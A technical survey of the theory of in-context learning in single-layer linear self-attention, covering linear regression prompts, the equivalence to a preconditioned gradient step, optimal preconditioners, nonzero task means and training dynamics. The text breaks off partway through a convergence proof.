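# How single-layer self-attention models learn in context: the theory and its assumptions

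## In-context learning and the simplified model used to study it

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a new task from examples in its prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed. The weights are the network's adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large model, and ordinary machine learning works by changing them. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the ability with the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which a model completes with "dog" even though nothing in the prompt mentions French or translation. If the examples pair words with their opposites instead, the same model with the same weights answers with an opposite.

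*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) measured in-context learning in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. A few-shot prompt typically holds 10 to 100 examples and changes no weights, whereas fine-tuning updates the weights on thousands of labelled examples of one task. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The gain was far larger on an antonym task in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), where the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the right answer in 0.0% of cases with no examples, 30.8% with one, 83.2% with four and 95.5% with 32.

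The weights are identical in all of these antonym runs, so the improvement must come from the computation the model performs on the prompt. Whatever the model extracts from the examples exists only in the intermediate numbers of that computation. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) describe a further puzzle in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review of open problems in that field. Language models are trained only to predict the next piece of text, yet they become competent at tasks that were never part of that training objective. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a task from scratch when it processes the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training data.

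That question is hard to answer for a real language model, because nobody can list all the tasks in its training text. Theorists therefore study a much simpler setup, with a single attention layer and a family of regression problems whose correct answers are already known from statistics. According to Maleki and colleagues, most of the rigorous results on in-context learning concern linear regression, single-layer linear attention, or both.

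### Attention with and without the softmax

Current language models are transformers, a type of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maps each token to a vector called its embedding, which had 512 entries in the original transformer. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has a self-attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Only attention can carry information from the examples to the unanswered item at the end of the prompt, so the theory concentrates on attention.

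Self-attention multiplies each token's embedding by three learned matrices to obtain a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. (The query vector is a part of the attention mechanism. "The query" on its own will always mean the last, unlabelled input of a prompt.) To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query vector with the key vector of every token. These scores determine how much of each token's value vector goes into the update. With the query, key and value vectors as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the formula of Vaswani and colleagues is

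Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V,

where d_k is the number of entries in a key vector. The softmax turns a list of scores s₁, s₂, … into the weights exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), which are positive and sum to one. The output is therefore a weighted average of the value vectors. Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, since very large scores would leave the softmax with almost no gradient to train on.

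The theoretical papers mostly write the same operation with tokens as the columns of a matrix E. In the notation of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, a softmax layer with one attention head computes

f(E) = E + W_P W_V E · softmax((W_K E)ᵀ W_Q E / ρ).

Here W_K, W_Q and W_V produce the keys, queries and values. The projection matrix W_P brings the result back to the size of an embedding, and ρ is a scaling constant. The leading E appears because a transformer layer adds its result to its input. A full transformer runs several such heads in parallel in every layer, and the original design used eight.

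Two changes lead from this formula to linear attention. One is to delete the softmax, which von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, describe as their only departure from the standard attention layer. The raw scores then serve as weights themselves. They can be negative, and they need not sum to one. The other change is to merge matrices. The scores equal Eᵀ(W_Kᵀ W_Q)E, so the key and query matrices affect the output only through their product, and the same holds for W_P and W_V. Writing W_KQ and W_PV for the two products, and setting ρ to the number N of labelled examples, Zhang and colleagues arrive at

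f(E) = E + W_PV E (Eᵀ W_KQ E) / N.

The merged form can produce every output that the four separate matrices can. The separate matrices can also produce every output of the merged form if the key, query and value vectors have at least as many entries as the embeddings. However, *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites work in which merged and separate matrices followed markedly different paths during training. The layer is called "linear" only because it has no softmax. The matrix E appears three times in the last term, so the output is a cubic function of the prompt's entries, and the layer can multiply one token's entries by another's.

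Theorists still use this layer. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (November 2026) again drops the softmax and merges the key and query matrices to make its analysis possible. Linear attention is also used outside theory, and *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (2026) notes that mechanisms of this kind are becoming more common in real-world models.

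### The regression test problem

Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022 to study in-context learning on functions instead of text. One chooses a class of functions, draws a function at random from it, evaluates it at some random inputs, and asks the model for its value at one more input. Their simplest class, and the one on which most later theory rests, is the class of linear functions. For each prompt they draw a task vector w with d entries from a Gaussian distribution, draw inputs x₁, …, x_N and x_query in the same way, and compute the labels yᵢ = w·xᵢ. The prompt is

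(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_N, y_N, x_query),

and the correct answer is w·x_query. In terms of the translation prompt, a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) corresponds to "maison → house", x_query corresponds to "chien", and w plays the part of the unstated rule that connects the two languages.

Each prompt has a new w, so a model can't do well by storing one fixed answer in its weights and must extract information about w from the examples. Garg and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on such prompts, with d = 20 and no text, and the transformers were nearly as accurate as least squares. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant in which the labels carry random noise, yᵢ = w·xᵢ + εᵢ, and the pretraining task vectors come from a finite pool.

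To feed a prompt to a linear attention layer, Zhang and colleagues put each input and its label into one column:

```
E = ⎡ x₁   x₂   …   x_N   x_query ⎤
    ⎣ y₁   y₂   …   y_N   0       ⎦
```

The matrix has d + 1 rows and N + 1 columns. Its bottom-right entry, where the query's label would go, is zero, and the layer's prediction ŷ is the number in that position of the output. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) uses a different layout, with inputs and labels in separate columns padded with zeros to equal length.

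With the paired layout, much of the layer turns out to be irrelevant. Only the bottom row of the output matters, so only the last row of W_PV has any effect. The query's column ends in a zero, so the last column of W_KQ has none. What remains is

ŷ = (last row of W_PV) · (E Eᵀ / N) · (first d columns of W_KQ) · x_query.

This leaves (d + 1)² of the 2(d + 1)² entries, or 441 of 882 when d = 20. The model uses the prompt's examples only through the matrix E Eᵀ / N, which contains averages of the products of inputs with inputs, inputs with labels, and labels with labels.

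A case with d = 1 shows how fixed weights can serve different tasks. The last row of W_PV is (0, 1), so a token's value is its label. The first column of W_KQ is (0.4, 0), so the score between a token and the query is 0.4 times the product of their inputs. For the task w = 3, suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) and the query 4. The examples' scores are 0.4 × 1 × 4 = 1.6 and 0.4 × 2 × 4 = 3.2. The query's own column has label 0 and adds nothing, so the prediction is (1.6 × 3 + 3.2 × 6) / 2 = 12, which is correct. If the task changes to w = −5, the labels become −5 and −10, and the same weights give the correct prediction, (1.6 × (−5) + 3.2 × (−10)) / 2 = −20. The number 0.4 is the inverse of the average squared input, (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5. For inputs with a different average square, the same layer's predictions would generally be wrong. Von Oswald and colleagues interpret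 such sums as one step of gradient descent on the prompt's examples.

Nobody sets these matrices by hand in the theory of training. Pretraining adjusts them over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues draw w from a Gaussian with identity covariance and the inputs from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Λ, and they minimise the population loss

L = ½ E[(ŷ − w·x_query)²],

which is half the squared error averaged over infinitely many prompts. They count the error at the query alone, as von Oswald and colleagues do. Garg and colleagues instead ask for a prediction after every example and average all the errors, which is closer to how language models train.

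### Least squares, ridge regression and the Bayes-optimal predictor

Linear regression suits this purpose because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, "the statistically natural answers are known", so researchers can compare a trained layer with the best possible method instead of only checking that its error is small.

Least squares chooses the vector ŵ that minimises the sum of squared errors on the examples, Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŵ·xᵢ)². With the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y, the solution is

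ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

and the prediction is ŵ·x_query. Without noise, d examples in general position are enough to recover w exactly. With fewer than d, infinitely many vectors fit the examples perfectly and the inverse in the formula does not exist. The usual convention is then to take the shortest vector that fits.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights and minimises Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŵ·xᵢ)² + λ‖ŵ‖². Its solution is

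ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

For the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), XᵀX is 5 and Xᵀy is 15, so least squares gives ŵ = 3. Ridge regression with λ = 1 gives 15/(5 + 1) = 2.5, which lowers the prediction for the query 4 from 12 to 10. This makes the prediction worse if the labels are exact, but if they are noisy, some of the estimated slope may come from noise, and pulling the estimate towards zero lowers the error on average.

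How hard to pull depends on how the tasks and the noise arise, and the Bayes-optimal predictor makes this precise. It is the average of all the labels the query could have, weighted by their probability given the prompt:

ŷ = E[y | x_query, x₁, y₁, …, x_N, y_N].

No predictor has a lower expected squared error than the conditional mean. As Akyürek and colleagues explain, the conditional mean minimizes the expected squared error for each prompt, so it also minimizes the average over prompts. If the entries of w are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance τ², and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the Bayes-optimal predictor is exactly ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ². The penalty λ = 1 above is therefore optimal when σ² = τ². As the noise goes to zero, the predictor becomes least squares. Optimality depends on the distribution of tasks, and a different distribution of w generally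 has a different best predictor.

### Two definitions

Zhang and colleagues define how a model was trained separately from how well it performs. Both definitions start from a class of functions h, a probability distribution over that class, a distribution over inputs, and a loss ℓ such as the squared error.

A model f is *trained on in-context examples* of the class if its weights θ minimise

E[ℓ(f_θ(P), h(x_query))],

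where P = (x₁, h(x₁), …, x_N, h(x_N), x_query) is a random prompt with a fixed number N of examples. The expectation runs over the function as well as the inputs.

A model *in-context learns* the class *up to error η* if, for every ε between 0 and 1, there is a prompt length beyond which its expected loss is at most η + ε. In symbols, some number M(ε) exists such that

E[ℓ(f(P), h(x_query))] ≤ η + ε for all prompts with M ≥ M(ε) examples.

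The context length M at test can differ from the length N in pretraining. η is the error that may remain no matter how many examples the prompt contains, for instance because the network is too simple for the class. The strength of a claim that a model in-context learns a class therefore depends entirely on the size of η. For example, when w has identity covariance, even a layer that always answers zero in-context learns the linear functions under this definition, with η equal to tr Λ, the sum of the input variances. The definition also only limits the average error, so a model can satisfy it and still fail badly on rare functions.

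The definition of in-context learning does not involve training, so a layer with hand-picked weights can satisfy it. A theory of training has to show that minimising the loss on prompts of length N produces a model that in-context learns the class, and how small η can be for that model.

### The simplifications

*Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025) describes using a single head, removing softmax and merging the weights into two matrices as "simplifications common in theoretical studies". Researchers also make assumptions about the prompts and the start of training. For example, Zhang and colleagues begin training with a W_PV whose only nonzero entry is at the bottom right and a W_KQ that is zero outside a positive semidefinite upper-left d × d block. A single small number σ sets the scale of both W_PV and W_KQ.

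| Simplification | What it makes tractable |
|---|---|
| One layer | The prediction is a single explicit formula in the prompt's entries. |
| No softmax | The prediction is a polynomial in the data, so its expected error has a closed form. |
| Merged matrices | Training involves two matrices instead of four, and the prediction behaves like that of a two-layer linear network. |
| Special starting weights | The unneeded blocks stay at zero and the two matrices stay in balance, so a proof can follow training to its end. |
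| Paired tokens | Each label sits in the same column as its input, so one layer can form the products yᵢxᵢ. |
| Gaussian, independent inputs | The averages in the loss depend on the inputs only through their covariance Λ. |
| One task per prompt | All examples carry information about the same w, so the layer can pool them in one sum. |
| Training directly on the test format | The pretraining loss is the same quantity as the in-context error under study. |

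## One linear attention layer as one step of gradient descent

### Multiplying out the layer

The layer's prediction depends only on the last row of W_PV and the first d columns of W_KQ. Let (uᵀ, v) be that row, where u has d entries and v is a single number. In those columns, let A be the d × d matrix formed by the first d rows, and let bᵀ be the row below it.

Take a prompt with M labelled examples. The token of example i is the column (xᵢ, yᵢ), so its value in the label position is u·xᵢ + v yᵢ, and its score with the query is xᵢᵀA x_query + yᵢ(b·x_query). The layer multiplies each value by its score, adds up the products and divides by M. The query's own token also enters the sum, with a zero in place of its label. Multiplying out the brackets gives five terms:

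ŷ = v gᵀA x_query + (u·g)(b·x_query) + uᵀS A x_query + v r (b·x_query) + (u·x_query)(x_queryᵀA x_query) / M.

Here g = (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, S = (1/M) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ and r = (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢ² are averages over the examples.

Three of the five terms are useless if every task vector w is as likely as −w, which holds for a Gaussian w with mean zero. Negating w and the label noise also negates every label and the correct answer. The first two terms contain the labels once, so they change sign too. The other three contain the labels twice or not at all, so they don't change. When the squared error is averaged over w and −w, those three terms can only increase it, so the best layer makes their sum zero.

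Setting u = 0 and b = 0 achieves this. It also removes the second term, but that costs nothing: the second term equals x_queryᵀ(b uᵀ)g, and the first term can produce the same number with a different A. With P = vAᵀ, what remains is

ŷ = x_queryᵀ P · (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

The matrix P can be any d × d matrix and is the only thing left to learn in pretraining. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) bases its proof on the same symmetry between w and −w.

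### The same formula as a gradient step

Suppose one wanted to fit a linear function ω·x to the prompt's examples by ordinary gradient descent. The vector ω is a working estimate of w, and it belongs to the prompt, not to the network. Gradient descent starts from some ω₀ and lowers the squared error

R(ω) = (1/2M) Σᵢ (ω·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

by moving against the gradient, which is (1/M) Σᵢ (ω·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. At ω₀ = 0 the gradient is simply −g. One step of size η therefore leads to ω₁ = ηg, and the prediction for the query becomes

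ω₁·x_query = η x_queryᵀ · (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

This is the layer's formula with P = ηI. For any other P, the layer's prediction equals that of a preconditioned gradient step, ω₁ = Pg, where P can lengthen the step in some directions and shorten it in others. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves this equivalence for a single layer and for a stack of layers, where each layer adds one step.

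The layer never computes ω₁ explicitly. Gradient descent first sums the vectors yᵢxᵢ and then takes the dot product of that sum with the query. Attention first takes the dot product of each xᵢ with the query and then sums the labels, weighted by those products. Both orders give the same number, so the equivalence concerns the layer's output.

Von Oswald and colleagues chose key, query and value matrices by hand to obtain such a step. For labels that are single numbers, their matrices are

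```
W_K = W_Q = ⎡ I  0 ⎤      W_V = ⎡ 0     0 ⎤      W_P = (η/M) I
            ⎣ 0  0 ⎦            ⎣ ω₀ᵀ  −1 ⎦
```

The key and query matrices keep the input and discard the label, so the score is xᵢ·x_query. The value is ω₀·xᵢ − yᵢ, the starting weights' error on example i. With ω₀ = 0, the value is −yᵢ, and the layer changes the query's label entry from 0 to −ω₁·x_query, where ω₁ is the weights after one gradient step. Multiplying this entry by −1 gives the prediction. The layer also changes each labelled example's yᵢ to yᵢ − ω₁·xᵢ, the part of the label left unfitted after the step, which a further layer can then fit.

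In this construction, the sum should run over the labelled examples only. If ω₀ = 0, the query token can stay in the sum because its value is zero. The construction is also not unique, because multiplying W_PV by any nonzero number and dividing W_KQ by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

In an example prompt with d = 2, the task vector is w = (2, −1), the labels are exact, and the query is (1, 2), so the correct answer is 2 − 2 = 0.

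| Input xᵢ | Label yᵢ | Score xᵢ·x_query | Label × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The last column adds up to 3, and dividing by the three examples gives a prediction of 1 for a plain step of size η = 1. Gradient descent sums the vectors yᵢxᵢ first, which gives (3, 0) and so g = (1, 0), and then takes the product with the query, which is again 1. Least squares correctly predicts 0, because its solution (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy is exactly (2, −1). The single step fails because both inputs are nonzero in the third example. That example's contribution to g mixes their effects, and one step doesn't separate them.

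Hand-built weights show only what a layer can do. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained single linear layers, with ten inputs and ten noiseless examples per prompt, and compared them with one gradient step of tuned size on 10,000 new tasks. The losses were identical. After a single rescaling, the trained matrices looked the same as the hand-built ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss. When the researchers stretched the inputs beyond the training interval, the layer and the gradient step both got worse, but their losses still matched.

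### From a possible solution to the best one

Three groups proved in 2023 that such a layer minimises its loss on these prompts by taking a gradient step. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett also showed that gradient flow reaches this minimiser from suitable starting weights. The other two proofs, by Ahn and colleagues and by Mahankali and colleagues, concern only the minimiser.

Ahn and colleagues take Gaussian inputs with covariance Λ, task vectors with identity covariance, and no noise. They show that the population loss reaches its global minimum when the only nonzero entry of W_PV is the one at the bottom right and W_KQ is zero outside its upper-left d × d block. In terms of the formula above, that block gives P = Γ⁻¹ with

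Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr Λ / N) I,

where N is the number of examples per pretraining prompt. This holds up to the usual rescaling of the two matrices.

The theorem of Mahankali and colleagues for linear labels allows noise but requires inputs with identity covariance. Their proof starts from the Bayes-optimal predictor, which here is ridge regression. Up to a constant, the loss equals the average squared distance between the weight vector that the layer implicitly applies to the query and the ridge solution ŵ. The layer cannot reproduce ŵ, but they show that replacing ŵ with a suitable multiple of Xᵀy changes the loss only by a constant that does not depend on the layer's weights. This holds because the distributions of the inputs and task vectors are unchanged by rotation, so the averages of Xᵀy ŵᵀ and Xᵀy yᵀX are both multiples of the identity matrix. A layer can match this multiple of Xᵀy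 exactly, and every layer that does so is a global minimiser.

The same argument covers labels that are nonlinear in the inputs. In their third theorem, Mahankali and colleagues draw a function f for each prompt and set yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ. They assume that rotating the inputs or reversing the sign of f leaves the distribution of f unchanged. A neural network of any depth and width satisfies this assumption if the weights of its first and last layers are independent standard Gaussians. The best linear attention layer still takes one gradient step on the linear least-squares problem, though perhaps with a different step size.

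The theorem does not guarantee small errors on such labels. Consider a family with two equally likely members, f(x) = ‖x‖² and f(x) = −‖x‖². It meets both conditions, but no linear function of x helps predict ‖x‖² when the inputs are symmetric around zero. The best step size is then zero, and the optimal layer outputs 0 for every query, however many examples the prompt holds. This limit comes from the architecture, since a single linear attention layer of this kind can do no better than a linear fit.

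Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, give the minimiser for general input covariance and noisy labels together. They work with the reduced formula, in which P is the only parameter, and show that the best P is unique. If the entries of w have variance ψ² and the noise has variance σ², it is

P = [ ((N+1)/N) Λ + ((tr Λ + σ²/ψ²)/N) I ]⁻¹.

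Without noise, this matrix is the Γ⁻¹ of Ahn and colleagues. When Λ = I and ψ² = 1, the matrix with noise is N/(N + d + 1 + σ²) times the identity, and the step size of Mahankali and colleagues works out to the same factor.

| Result | Inputs | Task vectors or functions | Best preconditioner P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | covariance Λ | covariance I, no noise | Γ⁻¹ |
| Mahankali and colleagues, linear labels | covariance I | covariance I, with noise | a multiple of I |
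| Mahankali and colleagues, skewed inputs | covariance Λ | covariance Λ⁻¹, with noise | a multiple of Λ⁻¹ |
| Mahankali and colleagues, nonlinear labels | covariance I | symmetric family of functions, with noise | a multiple of I |
| Wu and colleagues | covariance Λ | covariance ψ²I, with noise | the formula above |

### Why the optimal layer shrinks its prediction

In the worked example, N = 3 and Λ = I, so Γ = (4/3)I + (2/3)I = 2I. The optimal layer therefore multiplies g by one half and predicts 0.5, where the plain step predicted 1. This smaller step is better on average over prompts, but not for every query. It is better here because the correct answer is 0. For the query (1, 0), the correct answer is 2, and the plain step again predicts 1 while the optimal layer predicts 0.5, which is worse.

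For two-dimensional inputs with Λ = I, three noiseless examples and task vectors with identity covariance, a step of size c has an expected squared error of 4c² − 4c + 2. The error is 2 at both c = 1 and c = 0, so the plain step is no better on average than a layer that always predicts zero. The minimum error is 1, at c = 1/2.

The general formula follows from the same reasoning. The vector g is a measurement of the unknown w. For a given w its average over prompts is Λw, so Λ⁻¹g would be right on average. In any finite prompt, though, the examples' own covariance S differs from Λ by chance, and g = Sw plus noise scatters around Λw. The best linear estimate of w from g multiplies g by the covariance of w with g and divides by the second moment of g:

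P = E[w gᵀ] (E[g gᵀ])⁻¹.

The first factor is ψ²Λ. For Gaussian inputs Wu and colleagues calculate the second moment as

E[g gᵀ] = ψ²Λ [ ((N+1)/N) Λ + ((tr Λ + σ²/ψ²)/N) I ],

and dividing one by the other yields their P. If N were infinite, the bracket would be Λ and P would be Λ⁻¹. The extra pieces, all of order 1/N, measure the scatter. Λ/N and tr Λ/N come from the chance differences between S and Λ, and σ²/ψ² comes from label noise. A larger scatter makes the bracket larger and the step shorter. Adding noise with σ² = ψ² to the example, for instance, lowers the factor from 1/2 to 3/7.

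This resembles the shrinkage in ridge regression, but ridge regression does not shrink its estimate when the labels are noiseless and the examples determine w. The layer still does, because its single step leaves errors unrelated to noise. Ahn and colleagues therefore describe the term tr Λ/N as a regulariser that grows when there are few examples and the inputs vary a lot.

The amount of shrinkage also differs between directions. If Λ has variances 4 and 1 and there are ten examples without noise, the layer recovers on average 4/4.9, or about 82%, of the component of w along the first direction and 1/1.6, or 62.5%, along the second. The second input varies less, so the examples contain less information about its weight. Under the other assumption in the table, where w has covariance Λ⁻¹, inputs that vary little have large weights. Every direction then contributes equally to the labels, and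 the layer shrinks them all by the same factor.

All of this shrinkage is tuned to the length N of the pretraining prompts, and the layer keeps it when a prompt is shorter or longer. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) shows how this can hurt predictions on short prompts. A layer pretrained on 1,000 examples per prompt hardly shrinks at all. With no examples it predicts zero, which is the best possible prediction when the mean of w is zero. With noiseless labels and anywhere from 1 to d − 2 examples, its predictions are less accurate than with no examples, because it shrinks a very noisy g as little as it would shrink one computed from 1,000 examples.

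### A fixed matrix in place of an inverse

Dividing through by the number of examples, one can write the ridge solution as

ŵ = (S + (λ/M) I)⁻¹ g,

and the layer's implicit estimate as Pg. Both methods start from the same vector g and multiply it by a matrix. Ridge regression computes its matrix afresh from the inputs in the prompt. The layer uses the same P for every prompt, since P consists of trained weights, and the best it can do is to fit P to the prompts it will meet on average.

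In the worked example, S has 2/3 on the diagonal and 1/3 off it. Its inverse has 2 on the diagonal and −1 off it, and turns g = (1, 0) into the correct vector (2, −1). The off-diagonal entries separate the two inputs that the third example had mixed. The optimal P is half the identity matrix because inputs in general are uncorrelated. It turns g into (0.5, 0).

No other choice of weights would make the layer equivalent to ridge regression. The layer's output is a polynomial of degree at most three in the entries of the prompt, whereas ridge regression uses the inverse of S, which is not a polynomial in those entries. Mahankali and colleagues give this inverse as the reason the layer cannot match the Bayes-optimal predictor exactly.

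Wu and colleagues describe the layer's computation as a regularised Newton step. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. For squared error that matrix is S, and the method reaches the least-squares solution in one step from any starting point. The layer uses a smoothed version of Λ in place of S. As prompts get longer, S approaches Λ, and the layer's step approaches Newton's if the pretraining prompts were also long.

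Standard transformers can perform the missing division with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's entries from each entry and divides the result by their standard deviation. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, uses this to compute least squares with one input variable, where the slope is the covariance of inputs and labels divided by the variance of the inputs. The construction uses two linear attention layers with two heads each, and arranges the token's entries so that their standard deviation is proportional to the variance of the inputs. It is accurate only for prompts with many examples. Hagiwara also trained such a network to output the least-squares answer, with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, and found that it mainly used the same calculation.

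### Tasks that have something in common

The reduction from five terms to one relies on the assumption that w and −w are equally likely. This assumption is convenient but implausible for real tasks, which tend to share some structure. In the regression problem, shared structure means that the task vectors scatter around a nonzero mean μ. A predictor given μ should output μ·x_query before receiving any examples, and should use the examples only to correct that output.

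Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, analyse this case. The Bayes-optimal predictor is now ridge regression centred at μ, so that the penalty pulls the estimate towards μ instead of zero. The corresponding gradient step starts at μ:

ŷ = μ·x_query + x_queryᵀ P · (1/M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − μ·xᵢ) xᵢ.

In the worked example, suppose μ = (1, −1) and the task vectors scatter around it with identity covariance. The starting prediction is 1 − 2 = −1. The errors on the three examples are 1, 0 and 1, so the average in the formula is (2/3, 1/3). The best P is still half the identity, since it depends only on how the tasks scatter around their mean. The new estimate is (4/3, −5/6), which predicts −1/3. This estimate is much nearer to the true vector (2, −1) than the (0.5, 0) produced by the step from zero.

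Linear attention can compute the second part of this formula. Setting u = −vμ turns a token's value into v(yᵢ − μ·xᵢ), which is what the block ω₀ does in the matrices of von Oswald and colleagues. The first part is a problem because every term that involves the labelled examples multiplies x_query by an average over those examples, and none of these terms equals μ·x_query for a fixed μ.

Zhang, Wu and Bartlett show that the missing part has a price. Compared with the best step from μ, the best linear attention layer has an expected squared error that is higher by at least

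2/(3(M+1)) · μᵀΛμ,

where M is the number of examples both in pretraining and at test. No choice of weights avoids this excess. This lower bound grows with the square of the mean and falls in proportion to 1/M. The true excess cannot fall more slowly than that, they note, because a step from zero already comes within order 1/M of the best predictor. With enough examples the prompt reveals all of w, including the part it has in common with other tasks, and the starting point no longer matters.

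They fix this by adding the feed-forward part of the transformer block, also known as a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which theorists usually leave out. Their MLP is linear and multiplies every token by a matrix after the attention step. Because a transformer layer adds its result to its input, the query's token still contains x_query at that point, so an MLP matrix with last row (μᵀ, 1) can add μ·x_query to the output of the attention. They prove that every optimal block of this kind computes the gradient step from μ, and that its error matches that of the Bayes-optimal predictor up to a constant factor, provided that the noise in the labels is not small compared with the variation in w·x between tasks. This condition excludes the noiseless example above, where least squares makes no error but a single gradient step does.

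Zhang, Wu and Bartlett trained small GPT-2 models, with and without MLPs, to see whether larger networks behave similarly. The models had six layers with four heads each, and were trained on 20-dimensional noiseless problems with 40 examples.

| Mean of the task vectors | Loss with MLPs | Loss without MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| every entry 0 | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| every entry 10 | 0.013 | 8.871 |

For comparison, always answering zero would give a loss of 2,020 in the second row, and the lower bound for a single linear layer is about 33. The networks without MLPs therefore learned a great deal from their prompts, but their loss was hundreds of times the loss of the complete networks.

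Adding attention heads does not solve the problem either. *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a linear attention layer with d + 1 heads can produce every output that a layer with more heads can. In the paper's experiments, with ten inputs and ten noiseless examples, the loss fell markedly as the number of heads rose to d + 1, then stopped falling. It stayed above the loss of one gradient step from μ, and the gap grew roughly in proportion to ‖μ‖².

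Xie and colleagues close the gap with a smaller change than adding an MLP. The query's token normally has a zero in its label position, and the layer adds its result to that zero. They replace the zero with an initial guess ω·x_query, where ω is an additional trained weight vector. In training, a single head with this addition matched the gradient step from μ. When the mean of the tasks was zero and they inserted a fixed nonzero guess, the loss rose with the square of that guess.

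One of their theoretical claims is too strong. They say that for μ ≠ 0 and infinitely long prompts, the loss of the unmodified layer has no stationary point, that is, no weights at which its gradient is zero. But with infinitely many noiseless examples, S equals Λ, and a step from zero with P = Λ⁻¹ recovers w exactly, whatever its mean. The loss there is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient must also be zero. The claim also conflicts with the 1/M rate of Zhang, Wu and Bartlett. The experiments with ten examples do not depend on this claim.

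Xie and colleagues applied the idea to two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which rated the similarity of two sentences after seeing ten rated pairs. Adding a guess from a small separate model to each item in the prompt lowered both models' squared error. This is weak evidence about starting points, since the guesses also add information from another model, which could help almost any method.

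Even without such additions, a layer can store a crude starting prediction through the query's own token. Lee and colleagues take a layer pretrained on very long prompts and fine-tune it to answer without examples on one task w₀. If they update only the value matrix, the prediction without examples is (u·x_query)(x_queryᵀΛ⁻¹x_query) for some vector u. The second factor has mean d and varies little relative to that mean when d is large, so the product can approximate w₀·x_query. The remaining error is 2/(d+4) of the variance of w₀·x_query, or about 8% for d = 20. The layer can still learn other tasks from long prompts, and on the opposite task −w₀ the added error is only 1/(d+4)² of that variance. Fine-tuning all the weights removes the error on prompts without examples. However, when given unlimited examples, the layer then does no better on w₀ or −w₀ than one that always answers zero.

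Linear attention is restricted because it always multiplies three copies of the prompt together. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (Hagiwara, 2025) relaxes this restriction by adding a trainable bias matrix to each of the three factors. The extended layer can output a constant, a copy of its input, or a product of only two matrices from the prompt. Hagiwara combines several of these layers to implement gradient descent for ridge regression.

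## How training finds the gradient-step solution

The linear attention layer with the lowest loss takes one preconditioned gradient step, with P = Γ⁻¹ when the labels have no noise, but this doesn't guarantee that pretraining finds that layer. Gradient descent changes the weights to reduce the loss and stops wherever the loss is flat. If the loss were convex, curving upwards everywhere like a bowl, every flat point would be a global minimum. The loss of a linear attention layer isn't convex, because the output depends on products of weights from W_PV and W_KQ, so gradient descent could stop at a flat point that isn't a global minimum.

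One input dimension is enough to see the problem. Let the inputs have variance 1. Leaving out the blocks that the best layer doesn't need, two weights remain: v, the bottom-right entry of W_PV, and a, the top-left entry of W_KQ. The prediction is va·g·x_query, where g is the average of the products yᵢxᵢ, and the population loss is

L = ½(1 − 2va + Γv²a²), with Γ = 1 + 2/N.

Every pair with va = 1/Γ is a global minimum, including v = a = 1/√Γ and v = a = −1/√Γ. The loss is not convex, because at the midpoint between these two minima, v = a = 0, the layer always outputs zero and the loss is ½, which is higher than at either minimum. The gradient is zero at this midpoint, since changing v has no effect while a is zero, and changing a has no effect while v is zero. The midpoint is a saddle point because nearby the loss is lower where v and a have the same sign and higher where they have opposite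 signs.

Training can converge to v = a = 0. If it starts from v = σ and a = −σ, gradient flow shrinks both weights at the same rate, so they stay equal and opposite as they approach zero.

### The convergence proof

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that gradient flow on the population loss converges to a global minimum from a certain family of initializations when the labels are noiseless and the inputs and task vectors are Gaussian.

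They first write the prediction as a quadratic form,

ŷ = θᵀHθ,

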